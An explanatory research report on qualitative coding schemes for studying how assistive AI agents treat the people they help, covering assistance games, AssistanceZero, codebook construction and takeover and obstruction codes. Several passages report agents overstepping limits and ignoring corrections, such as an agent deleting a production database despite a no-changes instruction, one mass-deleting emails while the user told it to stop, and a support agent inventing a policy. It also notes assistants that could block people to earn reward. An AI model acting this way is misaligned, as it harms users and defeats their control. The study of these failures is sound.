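# Qualitative coding schemes for annotating assistive agent trajectories

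## What does coding an assistant's behaviour show that a score does not?

Qualitative coding is a method from the social sciences in which a researcher attaches named categories to parts of a record, such as an interview transcript or video, according to written rules. Researchers who study AI agents use it to examine how an agent behaves towards the person it is helping. The more common way to judge such an agent is to score the result, for example by whether the task got done or how many tests the finished program passes. Two agents can earn the same score even if one hinders the person for much of the session.

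The *assistant* is the agent that acts to help, which may be a character in a video game, a robot arm or a program that edits code. The *helped person* is the person whose goal the assistant should serve. The assistant cannot observe that goal directly, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does and says, and it can be wrong.

### The assistance game

The usual mathematical model of this situation is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Alan Fern's group in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's in 2016. The game starts with a randomly drawn state $s_1$ and parameter θ, which stands for whatever distinguishes this person's goal from other possible goals. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step $t$, until the last step $T$, the person chooses an action $a_t^H$ and the assistant chooses an action $a_t^R$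 in the same environment. These actions move the world from state $s_t$ to the next state, and both players receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)$. The assistant can base each choice on the whole history of states and actions, which is its only evidence about this particular person's θ.

The person's actions therefore earn reward and also give the assistant information about θ, and the action that is best for one purpose may be poor for the other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats this tension as central to the problem. How much the assistant can learn from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats as a distinctive feature of these games. For example, if a careful player breaks a block, the block was probably wrong, but a clumsy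 player may have broken it by accident.

Let $r_t$ be short for the shared reward at step $t$. The quantity that a pair of players tries to make large is the expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the person's and the assistant's policies, or rules for choosing actions. The formula sums the shared reward over all the steps, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to give later rewards less weight, and averages this sum over the possible goals and courses of play.

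Every reward in that sum depends on θ. In a laboratory, the experimenter chose θ and can look it up, but outside the laboratory nobody can write it down. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted explicit page navigation. Tests can stand in only for the part of θ that somebody thought to test. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding assistants. They looked for places where the assistant departed from what developers asked for or intended, and left out developers' preferences, desires, interests and values because chat logs offer no reliable evidence of those. Even for intentions, they counted a breakdown only where the developer objected in the chat, so they missed cases where the developer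 silently fixed the code by hand.

Some assistants are trained without θ. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to maximise the person's empowerment, which is roughly the person's influence over what happens next. This helps the assistant's designer, but a researcher who wants to know whether the help served the person's actual goal still cannot compute a return without θ.

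### A house that only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in which θ is fully explicit. Their Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block (air counts as a type). The parameter θ is a house, written out as a complete grid of blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players can walk about, place blocks and break them. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the edit distance between the current state and the house, the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn one into the other. The reward is the fall in that distance from one step to the next:

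$$R = d(s_t, \theta) - d(s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

A correct placement or breakage thus earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The formula in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which contradicts the signs its authors give in words.)

Their assistant, also called AssistanceZero, has a neural network that predicts from the history which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible continuations, then acts.

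The team compared assistants on three averages: the percentage of the house the pair completed, the number of actions the person took (placing or breaking a block), and the percentage of the house the assistant built. They ran 1,000 episodes with a simulated person, a model trained to imitate human players. Alone, the simulated person completed 70.8% of the house and took 200 actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, the simulated person took 158 actions, and the assistant built 27.0% of the house.

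Sixteen real people then played. Each built the same house five times, following a transparent blueprint that was overlaid on the game and hidden from every assistant. The first round was practice. In the other four, in varying order, the participant built alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with a baseline fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the human expert 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned baseline 1.7. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone, though the figures of 158 and 200 come from the simulation.

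AssistanceZero saves people work, but there is less evidence on how it responds when a person disagrees with it. Laidlaw and colleagues' main illustration is a video in which the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The person breaks one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant then helps to break the rest. The main text adds that participants were impressed by this ability to learn from corrections, and Appendix C.1 includes a questionnaire item, "The assistant learned from its mistakes", which participants rated on a five-point agreement scale. Neither this evidence nor the three averages show how often participants broke a block to correct the assistant, or how often the assistant carried on regardless. Somebody could count both by watching all the recordings.

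A footnote in the same paper describes a worse problem. Before AssistanceZero, the team had trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but these learned to build almost nothing. The team then tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself. The three averages would not expose such an assistant. The number of human actions falls and the share built by the assistant rises whether the assistant relieves the person of work or shuts them out.

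### Equal scores, different assistants

An invented example shows what a score can miss. Two people each build a house that needs 200 correct block actions. In both games, the person contributes 150 of these actions, the assistant contributes 50, and the house is completed. The first assistant places its 50 blocks and otherwise walks about. The second also places 50, but on ten occasions it breaks a block that the person has just put in the right place, then puts it back ten steps later.

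All three averages are identical for the two assistants. The houses are complete, the people took 150 actions each, and each assistant's net share is 25%, since damage and repair cancel. The sum of rewards is also identical, because each breakage subtracts 1 and each repair adds it back. Discounting separates the assistants only slightly. A breakage at step $t$ with a repair $k$ steps later changes the return by $-\gamma^{t-1}(1-\gamma^k)$. With γ = 0.95, the value the AssistanceZero team used in training, and a delay of ten steps, the change is −0.40 at the first step and about −0.0025 at step 100. The penalty depends only on the timing of the breakage and repair, so it does not reflect whether the missing wall confused the person.

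With the shared reward, the PPO assistants either idled or fell into such a loop, placing and breaking the same block over and over. Some training variants produced assistants with a negative share of the house, meaning that they did more damage than building. One had a share of −4.2%, but the simulated person working with it still completed 69.9% of the house, using 207 actions instead of the 200 it took alone. Those figures are consistent with the person repairing the damage in a few extra actions, although averages cannot confirm this. Unrepaired damage is easier to see because it lowers completion, which fell to 62.4% with the worst variant, whose share was −14.4%.

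Real pairs of agents with equal scores can differ widely as well. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. They counted how often one cook's action set up a later action by the other and the result went into a finished soup, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other carries it to the pot. Two agents, each playing with a copy of itself, both earned a reward of 120, but one pair averaged 10.23 such handovers and the other 1.82. In games with 31 students, reward correlated strongly with cooperation in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a soup alone (0.81), but only weakly where either could (0.19), because a capable person can earn the team's reward even with a useless partner.

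The same holds for conversation. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) compared sessions in which people worked with language models on tasks such as planning a trip. They counted the tokens in each session, the word fragments that language models process, giving full weight to what the user wrote and half weight to what the user had to read. Among travel plans in the top quality band, this weighted token count ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70. They then had a language model label each utterance by its function. To rank the sessions, they put quality and token count on a common scale within each task and subtracted the count from the quality. Users repaired a misunderstanding an average of 0.22 times per session in the top quarter of that ranking and 0.83 times in the bottom quarter. Part of that gap must come from the ranking itself,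 because it penalises long sessions, which have more room for repairs. But the labels also show which party made the repairs, which a token count cannot.

### Codes, log measures and ratings

To find such things, a researcher goes back to the *trajectory*, the time-ordered record of states, actions and messages of the assistant and the person it helps. An *episode* is one run of assistance, from the start of a task to its end. An *event* is a stretch of an episode that a researcher labels. Usage varies, and Tang and colleagues use "episode" for a single breakdown, which this report would call an event.

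The label is a *code*, a named category of behaviour with a written rule for when it applies. The *codebook* is the full set of codes with their definitions, rules for borderline cases and examples. *What Individuals Experience During Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Task Performance*, a psychological study, has a well-documented codebook that lists each category's name, definition, logical relations to other categories, typical examples, and differences from similar categories. A *coder* is a person who applies the codebook to trajectories, and a *judge model* is a language model used in place of a coder. Because coding takes judgement, researchers have coders label the same material independently and report the *inter-rater reliability*, the extent to which they assign the same codes, usually corrected for chance agreement.

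Four behaviours matter most when the person's goal is hidden:

- In *agent takeover*, the assistant does a part of the task that the helped person was doing or meant to keep. (In *user takeover* the person takes control back and works alone.)
- In *obstruction*, the assistant's action blocks, undoes or delays what the helped person is doing.
- In an *ignored correction*, the helped person signals that something is wrong, and the assistant could respond but carries on unchanged.
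- With a *misread goal*, the assistant acts on a wrong idea of what the helped person wants.

A coder would find ten obstructions in the second invented game and none in the first. The overly tall wall counts as a misread goal until the person breaks a block. The assistant then changes course, so the coder would not mark an ignored correction.

A code differs from a *log measure*, which a program computes from the trajectory by a fixed formula, such as the number of human actions or the count of handovers in Overcooked. Log measures are easy to compute and exactly repeatable, and a good one could catch part of what the three averages miss. The building game records who last touched each cell, so a program could count how often the assistant breaks the person's blocks. Some of those blocks will have been mistakes that it helps to break, and the program can identify them by checking against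 θ. When a coding assistant deletes a developer's function, there is no θ to check against, so somebody has to read the surrounding messages to tell whether the deletion helped. Biswas and colleagues ran into the same limit when counting handovers. Where cooperation was optional, the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the handovers that their human partners started, but the formula treats any onion on the counter as the start of a handover, though a player may have put it there just to free a hand.

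A questionnaire *rating* differs from both because the person being helped gives it, typically once, after the episode. It is the only one of the three that comes from somebody who knows θ first-hand, and it can reflect annoyance that doesn't appear in the log. But it doesn't show where in the episode something went wrong, or how often. A participant who gives the assistant 3 out of 5 for learning from its mistakes may have seen one failure or six. Ratings can also move in unexpected directions. Imai and colleagues tested six ratings and found that, with quality held fixed, only satisfaction fell reliably as sessions became more costly, while users' confidence in the result rose.

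Codes can also miss failures, as the idle PPO assistants show. An assistant that stands still throughout the game obstructs nobody and takes nothing over, so a coder who looked only for those behaviours would find no fault with it. Codes therefore need to be paired with a measure of what the assistant accomplishes. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work through a computer's command line, multiplies the task success rate by a collaboration score, which comes from checklists that the assistant must satisfy in full. High success then cannot make up for poor collaboration, but the product does not show which of the two was low. An assistant that succeeds at 90% of tasks with a collaboration score of 0.5 gets 0.45, and so does one that succeeds at 50% with a collaboration score of 0.9, although a developer would have different complaints about each.

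## How is a codebook for assistance episodes built?

Researchers can get their codes in three ways. In *inductive* coding, they describe what they see in the recordings and build categories from the descriptions. In *deductive* coding, they take categories from a theory or an existing scheme and look for them in the recordings. In *abductive* coding, they apply provisional categories to the recordings, pay special attention to cases that fit badly, revise the categories and repeat the process.

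Takeover, obstruction, ignored corrections and misread goals are deductive codes. A researcher could list them before watching any games, because all four are things that can go wrong when only one of two players knows the goal. But such a list can miss behaviour such as assistants idling in the building game, which anyone watching the recordings without a list would soon have noticed.

Inductive coding carries the opposite risk, that the categories fit little beyond the recordings they came from. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) inductively derived nine categories from failed runs of AI agents that served a simulated shop customer, diagnosed faults in cloud services or did tasks on the web. They then used these categories, unchanged, to code 45 failed runs from other groups' collections. The percentages they report imply that 44 of the 45 fell into one of the nine. Two broad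 categories, failing to follow instructions or a plan and misinterpreting a tool's output, accounted for 30 of the runs, so the test was less demanding than the total suggests.

Tang and colleagues used an abductive approach in their study of coding assistants, and other teams combine the approaches differently. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that debate a question before answering it. They set six broad categories in advance and drew the narrower ones from 3,211 failed debates.

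### From notes to stable codes

The inductive and abductive routes both begin with *open coding*, in which coders read a sample of episodes and describe, in their own words, whatever is relevant to the research question. Barke and colleagues' three coders wrote a memo for every failure they saw, including those from which the agent recovered. Each memo gave the step number, a short concrete description and a reason. After recording all the failures in a run, the coders identified the one that had caused the run to fail. Each run took them 20 to 24 minutes on average, or 62.5 hours for all 170 runs.

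Coders then group the descriptions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) follows the traditional sequence of grounded theory, a method for building theories from data. *Axial* coding follows open coding and relates and groups the descriptions. *Selective* coding then organises the groups around a few core categories. Throughout, coders compare each new case with the cases already under a code.

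Researchers usually revise their first grouping of codes. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently described 100 breakdowns and reconciled their descriptions into a first codebook. A language model then applied it to all 16,118 breakdowns in the study, and the researchers read ten from each subcategory to decide which codes to split, merge or redefine. They revised four subcategories in the second round. In the third, they merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction" because the former was rare (0.11%) and the two overlapped in meaning.

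Overlap is the better of those two reasons. The same codebook has a separate code for damage that is hard to reverse. That code applied to only 11 breakdowns (0.07%), but merging it into a larger category would hide cases worth tracking.

Coders recode the sample whenever a definition changes, because labels assigned under the old one may be wrong. They stop when new episodes no longer require a new code, a point known as *saturation*. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUPS, a scheme for labeling what programmers do while they use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The team started with activities they knew from their own use of Copilot. They then tried the scheme on themselves and three other people, who could type in their own label if none fitted. These trials added three states: debugging or testing, looking up documentation,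 and writing documentation. The last trial participant needed no new label, so the team judged that they had reached saturation and stopped at twelve states.

Saturation depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the codes. In the main CUPS study, 21 programmers assigned 3,137 labels and typed in their own only three times. Two of those three read "write a few letters and expect suggestion", which the researchers filed under "prompt crafting". Somebody else might have seen a new activity there. Broad codes also absorb new cases more easily than narrow ones. Pitre and colleagues had three people describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates before seeing the categories. Of the errors these people described, 98.1% fitted one of the six broad headings and 93.4% fitted a fine-grained category. A claim of saturation therefore means little unless the researcher also says how fine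 the codes are. (Software can now carry out much of this process, as *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) shows.)

### What an entry contains

If an entry has only a name and a definition, coders have to settle borderline cases themselves and may settle them differently. A fuller entry specifies what evidence the code requires and where it stops applying. Here is an invented entry for the building game, in which a blueprint records the house the person wants.

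| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Undone work |
| Definition | The assistant removes a block that the helped person has put in the right place. |
| Observable evidence required | The log shows that the person placed the block and that the assistant broke it. The blueprint has this type of block in this cell. The coder notes the step number of both actions. |
| Include | Removals that the assistant later repairs. Removals that the person does not seem to notice. |
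| Exclude | Blocks that the person put in the wrong place. Blocks in a part of a wall that the person has started to take down, for example to get inside. |
| Near miss | The assistant puts a block in a doorway just as the person is walking through. This gets in the person's way but undoes nothing, so another code applies. |
| Example | At step 212 the person finishes a row of the north wall. At step 215 the assistant breaks the last plank in the row, and at step 225 it puts the plank back. This is one event, from step 215 to step 225. |

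The near miss and the exclusions cover cases that a definition leaves open. Without the second exclusion, for instance, a coder might count an assistant that helps the person open up a wall.

A coding assistant has no blueprint, so annotators would need other evidence, such as the developer restoring a deleted function or objecting in the chat. The codebook entry would then have to drop its rule about removals that the person does not notice, so the annotation code would cover fewer cases than it does in the game.

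Barke and colleagues also turned each of their definitions into a few yes/no questions. Coders can easily confuse the category for departing from a correct plan with the one for making a wrong plan, so they separate the two by asking whether the plan was correct.

### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe the whole process of building a codebook for failures between people and AI agents. They drew incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise press reports and link to them. They found 950 candidates and kept 695, excluding those where the system was not an agent, where it had caused no actual failure, or where the failure had not arisen between the agent and the people around it.

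Wang and colleagues took the top level of their scheme from the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction by Saleema Amershi's group, which distinguish four stages: initially, during interaction, when wrong, and over time. They folded the initial stage into the second because people still have questions, while an agent is working, about what it is and what it can do. They also coded autonomy as low if the person took part in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) and high if the agent went ahead on its own in between (242).

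To derive the failure modes, two authors open-coded a random sample of 200 incidents, briefly describing what had broken down in each and assigning it to a stage. They grouped the descriptions within each stage and took the candidate modes to the full team, which merged, split and reworded them. After each revision, the two authors recoded the 200 incidents to check that the modes still covered them and that the boundaries between modes were still clear. The definitions stabilised after more than sixteen rounds.

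The two authors then independently coded 139 incidents, 20% of the total, and calculated κ (kappa), a measure of inter-rater reliability, for each mode. They divided the other 556 between them, so most incidents had only one coder.

| Stage | Failure mode | What happens | Incidents | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 0.93 |
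| | Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information comes from or whether a human checked it | 224 | 0.92 |
| | Limited visibility | People cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than people understood they had delegated | 261 | 0.89 |
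| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | People try to stop the agent or bring in a human, but do not regain control | 42 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | People cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 0.79 |
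| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what people now want | 56 | 0.74 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that people gave for one purpose spreads to other activities | 44 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several modes. The counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

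"No timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure" were originally one mode. The team split it because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. In another, an agent began deleting a user's emails en masse. The user repeatedly told it to stop, but had to get to a computer and kill the process. By then, more than 200 emails were gone. A pause before destructive actions would have helped in the first case, and a working stop command would have helped in the second.

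The split also shows a difference in autonomy that a single mode would have hidden. Of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention, 54 involved high autonomy, compared with 17 of the 42 in which an intervention failed. Wang and colleagues warn that such counts describe what the press reported, not how often each failure occurs.

They merged modes when the incidents showed the same breakdown from different positions. They added cases in which users could not tell what an agent had access to to "boundary violation", so this mode covers both a chatbot that denied knowing a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's, and an agent that bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones. It is the largest of the twelve modes, and a designer might well want to separate the two problems again.

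Researchers who code assistance episodes will find this procedure easier to reuse than the twelve modes. Press reports seldom follow a session action by action, so the modes do not distinguish an assistant that gets in a person's way from one that does the person's part of the work. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they might have divided the failures differently if most of their incidents had involved highly autonomous agents.

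### Evidence instead of intentions

Wang and colleagues based every mode on observable evidence in the source reports rather than on what the agent or the user might have intended. In one of their incidents, a company founder had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted the production database anyway. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, misunderstood it or given it too little weight, but the reports don't establish the reason. Two coders who guessed at it could easily disagree, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

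The rule still allows codes about what people believed, such as "unclear agent role", as long as a source documents the belief. For example, the support agent of the code editor Cursor signed its replies "Sam" and invented a company policy. Customers complained publicly about the policy, which is evidence that they took the replies for official statements.

Coders seem to find it harder to agree on the cause of a breakdown than on its form. Tang and colleagues' two human coders gave the same labels for form in 79% of cases, but for cause in only 65%. The cause was labeled "cannot determine" for 26.85% of all breakdowns and for nearly half of faulty-code breakdowns.

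### Borrowing an existing scheme

Building a codebook can take sixteen rounds of revision, and some researchers adapt an existing one instead. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) did this for part of *Sharp Tools*, a study of 19 developers who used Cursor's coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. To code what the developers did, the team took the CUPS scheme and added activities that autocomplete does not involve, such as watching the agent run or returning to an earlier point in the conversation.

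A code can change meaning when another study borrows it. In the original CUPS study, programmers labelled recordings of their own sessions within minutes of finishing. The code "deferring thought for later" (accepting a suggestion now and planning to check it afterwards) was therefore their own account of what they had been thinking. Kumar and colleagues kept this code, but researchers assigned it from recordings in which the developers thought aloud. If a developer accepted a change in silence, the researchers had much less evidence of whether the developer planned to check it later.

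The team wrote a new codebook for the conversations with the agent. They open-coded the traces of two participants, refined the codes on two more, and then finalized the codebook. To validate both codebooks, two authors coded one session, the second without seeing the first's labels. Agreement (κ) was 0.92 for the developers' actions and 0.89 for the conversations.

These values are as high as the best of Wang and colleagues' but rest on much less evidence. They come from one session, so any of the 42 codes across the two codebooks that did not come up in it went untested. The second author also received the time segments that the first had marked, so did not have to decide where an event began or ended. Wang and colleagues tested each mode on 139 incidents, but their two coders had also written the definitions, so their κ does not show how well a newcomer would apply the codebook.

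The conversation codebook codes what the developer asked for separately from what the agent did, an approach worth copying. Coders can record a request for an explanation and a change to the code without deciding whether the agent overstepped, and researchers can find the mismatches afterwards. Using this method, Kumar and colleagues found that the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for a change. Some developers welcomed this. One said that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another had to reject the change.

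### How much behaviour one label covers

Coders first need to know what unit they are labeling. The smallest common unit is the *step*, a single action such as placing a block. A *turn* is one message from the person, or everything the assistant does in reply. An event can span several steps or turns. A *session* is one sitting, which may include several episodes. For example, the developers in Kumar and colleagues' study worked through 33 issues in 19 sessions.

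Small units allow precise counts and timings. CUPS labels the stretches between one logged action and the next, which averaged around five seconds. But a small unit can separate a behaviour from what explains it. Tang and colleagues searched whole sessions for breakdowns because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3. Coders also find it harder to agree on small units. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people identified which agent in a group was responsible for a failure and which step was decisive. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

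If each episode gets only one label, a researcher cannot distinguish an assistant that undid the person's work once from one that undid it ten times. For behaviour such as obstruction, labelling each event is usually the best compromise, provided the codebook defines where an event begins and ends.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. The robot made 43 errors, some of which the researchers had programmed, such as forgetting the cup. Coders marked the start of each error as the first moment someone could have recognised it from the video. They separately marked when the person began to react and when the person's behaviour returned to normal.

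People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, on average 18.8 seconds after the error started, and the first reaction lasted 9.5 seconds on average. The delays varied widely (standard deviation 36.6 seconds), so coders who marked only the reactions would have placed many errors too late, and by very different amounts.

One error can also set off several reactions. In one interaction the robot dropped the coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. Stiber and colleagues coded what a person was reacting to, distinguishing the error itself from its later consequences. Of the 22 errors that the robot did not fix at once, 14 drew a total of 19 further reactions. They also coded each sentence a person spoke from 0 to 3 by how much it revealed about the error. "Oh, no no no" scores 1, a description of what went wrong scores 2, and a guess at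 the cause scores 3.

Separate codes also help when people react to something that isn't an error. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and some participants thought this was a mistake. With only one code for "something went wrong", a coder would have had to side with either the designers or the participants.

The coffee codebook has no code for the end of an error, so its labels do not show how long the robot's error continued after someone reacted. That duration would be one of the most useful measurements for a study of ignored corrections.

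In *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) annotated recordings of 23 employees doing exercises with a robotic well-being coach. They marked when each robot mistake began and ended, and did the same for moments when the person seemed uncomfortable. They use "interaction rupture" for either or both. Based on their reported totals, the person seemed uncomfortable for about 35% of the time that the robot was making a mistake. Some discomfort may have followed later, as with the coffee robot. Nobody can calculate this overlap from a study that keeps only the combined label.

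### One label or several

A single stretch of behaviour can fit more than one code. Barke and colleagues allowed only one category at the *critical failure*, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, and took that category as the root cause of the failed run. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it suits a study of assistance less well, because an assistant that obstructs somebody wastes their time and effort even if the pair recovers and finishes the task. In one set of 44 runs, the coders marked 295 failures, of which 44 were critical. Barke and colleagues also kept the full list so that other researchers can use it.

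Single labels have an advantage when researchers want to divide up time. CUPS allows one state per segment, which is a typing state if the programmer typed at any point and otherwise the state that took up most of the segment. The shares of time therefore add up to 100%, and Mozannar and colleagues could report that programmers spent 22.4% of an average session checking suggestions, more than on anything else. With multiple labels, the shares can add up to more than 100%, so each code has to be counted separately. Tang and colleagues allowed several labels for the form of a breakdown but told annotators to keep to the central ones, and 70% of breakdowns received only one.

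Most codebooks also need separate codes for "other" and "cannot determine". If many cases fall under "other", the codebook lacks a category, whereas frequent use of "cannot determine" means that the recordings lack evidence. In Tang and colleagues' study, only 0.34% of breakdowns had a form that fitted no other category, so the list of forms was close to complete. The cause was undetermined in 26.85%, and adding more causes to the codebook would not reduce that share, because the logs often left out the state of the project. Programmers in the CUPS study pressed an "IDK" (I don't know) button 353 times. Two people accounted for 244 of these, mainly because their video was unclear.

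Codebook designers also decide whether to put all the codes in one list. Tang and colleagues used four separate *axes*, or sets of codes that coders apply side by side: the form of a breakdown, its cause, its outcome (how severe the damage was and what it affected) and its resolution. For example, a developer asked why one slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The assistant took this as a request and changed the format of the slides, when the developer wanted all of them in landscape. The form of this breakdown is both overreach and misread intent. The cause is "scope overreach", the damage was easy to reverse, and the log does not record whether anyone resolved it. With a single list that allowed one label per breakdown, coders would have to choose between "overreach" and "easily reversed", although the first describes what the assistant did wrong and the second describes the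 damage.

The axes sometimes overlap. About two thirds of the breakdowns whose form was "self-initiated overreach" had "scope overreach" as their cause, which nearly repeats the description as the explanation. The resolution axis is clearer, and the two human coders agreed on whether a breakdown was resolved in 92% of cases, but the outcome was unknown for 90.67% of breakdowns. Among the 1,504 with a visible resolution, the assistant fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. The 5.52% figure is probably too low, since it leaves out developers who fixed the code without saying so.

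## What counts as takeover, and what counts as obstruction?

Researchers use the word "takeover" for two opposite events. Tang and colleagues say a developer took over when the developer took work back from an assistant. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "Takeover" in a similar sense, to name one style of working with an agent that browses the web. In robotics, control often passes the other way. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes systems that launch a "fully autonomous takeover" once the software is confident enough about the person's goal. Counting both kinds together would mix cases where assistants do too much with cases where people have stopped relying on them. A codebook therefore needs separate codes for agent takeover and user takeover.

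Annotators also have to distinguish agent takeover from ordinary help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. The person reaches the far end either way, but walks there only if the robot clears a path. Carrying the person is agent takeover if they meant to walk, but help if they asked to be carried.

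### A rule for each code

The table turns the short definitions into rules that a coder could apply to a log or video.

| Code | Applies when | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takeover | The assistant does a part of the task that the person was already doing or had claimed, without a request or an agreement | The person's recent actions on that part, or a message claiming it, followed by the assistant's action on the same part |
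| User takeover | The person stops or overrides the assistant and does the rest of that part alone | A pause, override or rejection, then only the person's actions until the part is finished |
| Obstruction | The assistant's action or position makes the person's action fail, undoes its result, or forces the person to wait or go round | A failed or repeated attempt, a reversed result, a wait or a detour |

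The most important words in the first rule are "already doing or had claimed". In the building game, every correct block the assistant places is one the person would otherwise have had to place, so without this condition all help would count as takeover. The assistant can build the south wall while the person works on the north wall without taking over, but it takes over if it finishes the row the person is laying, even if the row is correct and the person is pleased. Coders should record the person's reaction separately, since the developers in Kumar and colleagues' study reacted in opposite ways to changes they had not asked for.

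One event can be coded as both takeover and obstruction. If a player in Overcooked reaches for the last clean plate and the assistant grabs it first, the assistant has done the player's step and made the player's action fail.

A request excuses the assistant only for the work the person asked for. If a player types "finish this row", for example, the request doesn't cover building the roof. Agreements are harder to code because people often divide work without discussing it. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 25 people play Overcooked with four AI partners. One player wrote approvingly that in the first round the pair "always went clockwise". A codebook can treat such a pattern as an agreement once it has occurred a set number of times, for example when the person has fetched the plate three times in a row. If the assistant then fetches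 the plate, the coder marks a takeover.

Without such a threshold, coders would have to rely on their own idea of a good partner, and players disagree about what makes one. In one comment from the same study, a player praised an agent for letting them fetch the plate and deliver the soup, when the other bots had "rushed to do it themselves". In another, a player called an agent lazy because it held a plate and waited for them to cook.

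Some collisions are nobody's fault, as when two cooks meet in a passage one cell wide and one has to back out. A reasonable rule is to code an obstruction only if the assistant had a move that would have left the way clear. If it could have stepped aside after the first bump but stayed where it was, the obstruction starts at that point.

An assistant may also block a person who is about to make a mistake. The coder should still mark this as obstruction, but add a note that it was protective so that researchers can leave such cases out later. The note needs evidence from outside the assistant, such as the blueprint or an earlier instruction from the person, because an assistant with the wrong idea of the goal will treat correct actions as mistakes. For example, *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022), a paper on robot arms for disabled people, warns that when a user attempts something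 the robot has not learned, its corrections to the user's joystick commands can force the user into the wrong task.

### What the person would have done otherwise

To identify agent takeover or obstruction, coders have to judge a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise. For takeover, they judge whether the person would have done the work themselves. For obstruction, they judge whether the person's action would have succeeded, or succeeded sooner, without the assistant. In a simulation, a researcher can replay the same situation with a different assistant. With real people, coders have to estimate what would have happened from what the person did just before.

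The coder can pause the recording just before the assistant acts and write down the person's most likely next step, based on the last few actions, the direction of movement and anything the person is holding. The coder then watches the rest. If the person has laid four planks from left to right and is holding a fifth, the next step is clearly to lay it at the right end of the row. If the person is standing still, the coder chooses "cannot determine". Writing the guess down first stops the coder from inventing an intention to explain the person's later annoyance.

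The rest of the recording can then confirm or contradict the guess. A person who is blocked will often try the same move again. Agent takeover leaves less evidence, because once the assistant has finished the row, the person has nothing left to try. Labels for obstruction will therefore usually be better supported than labels for agent takeover.

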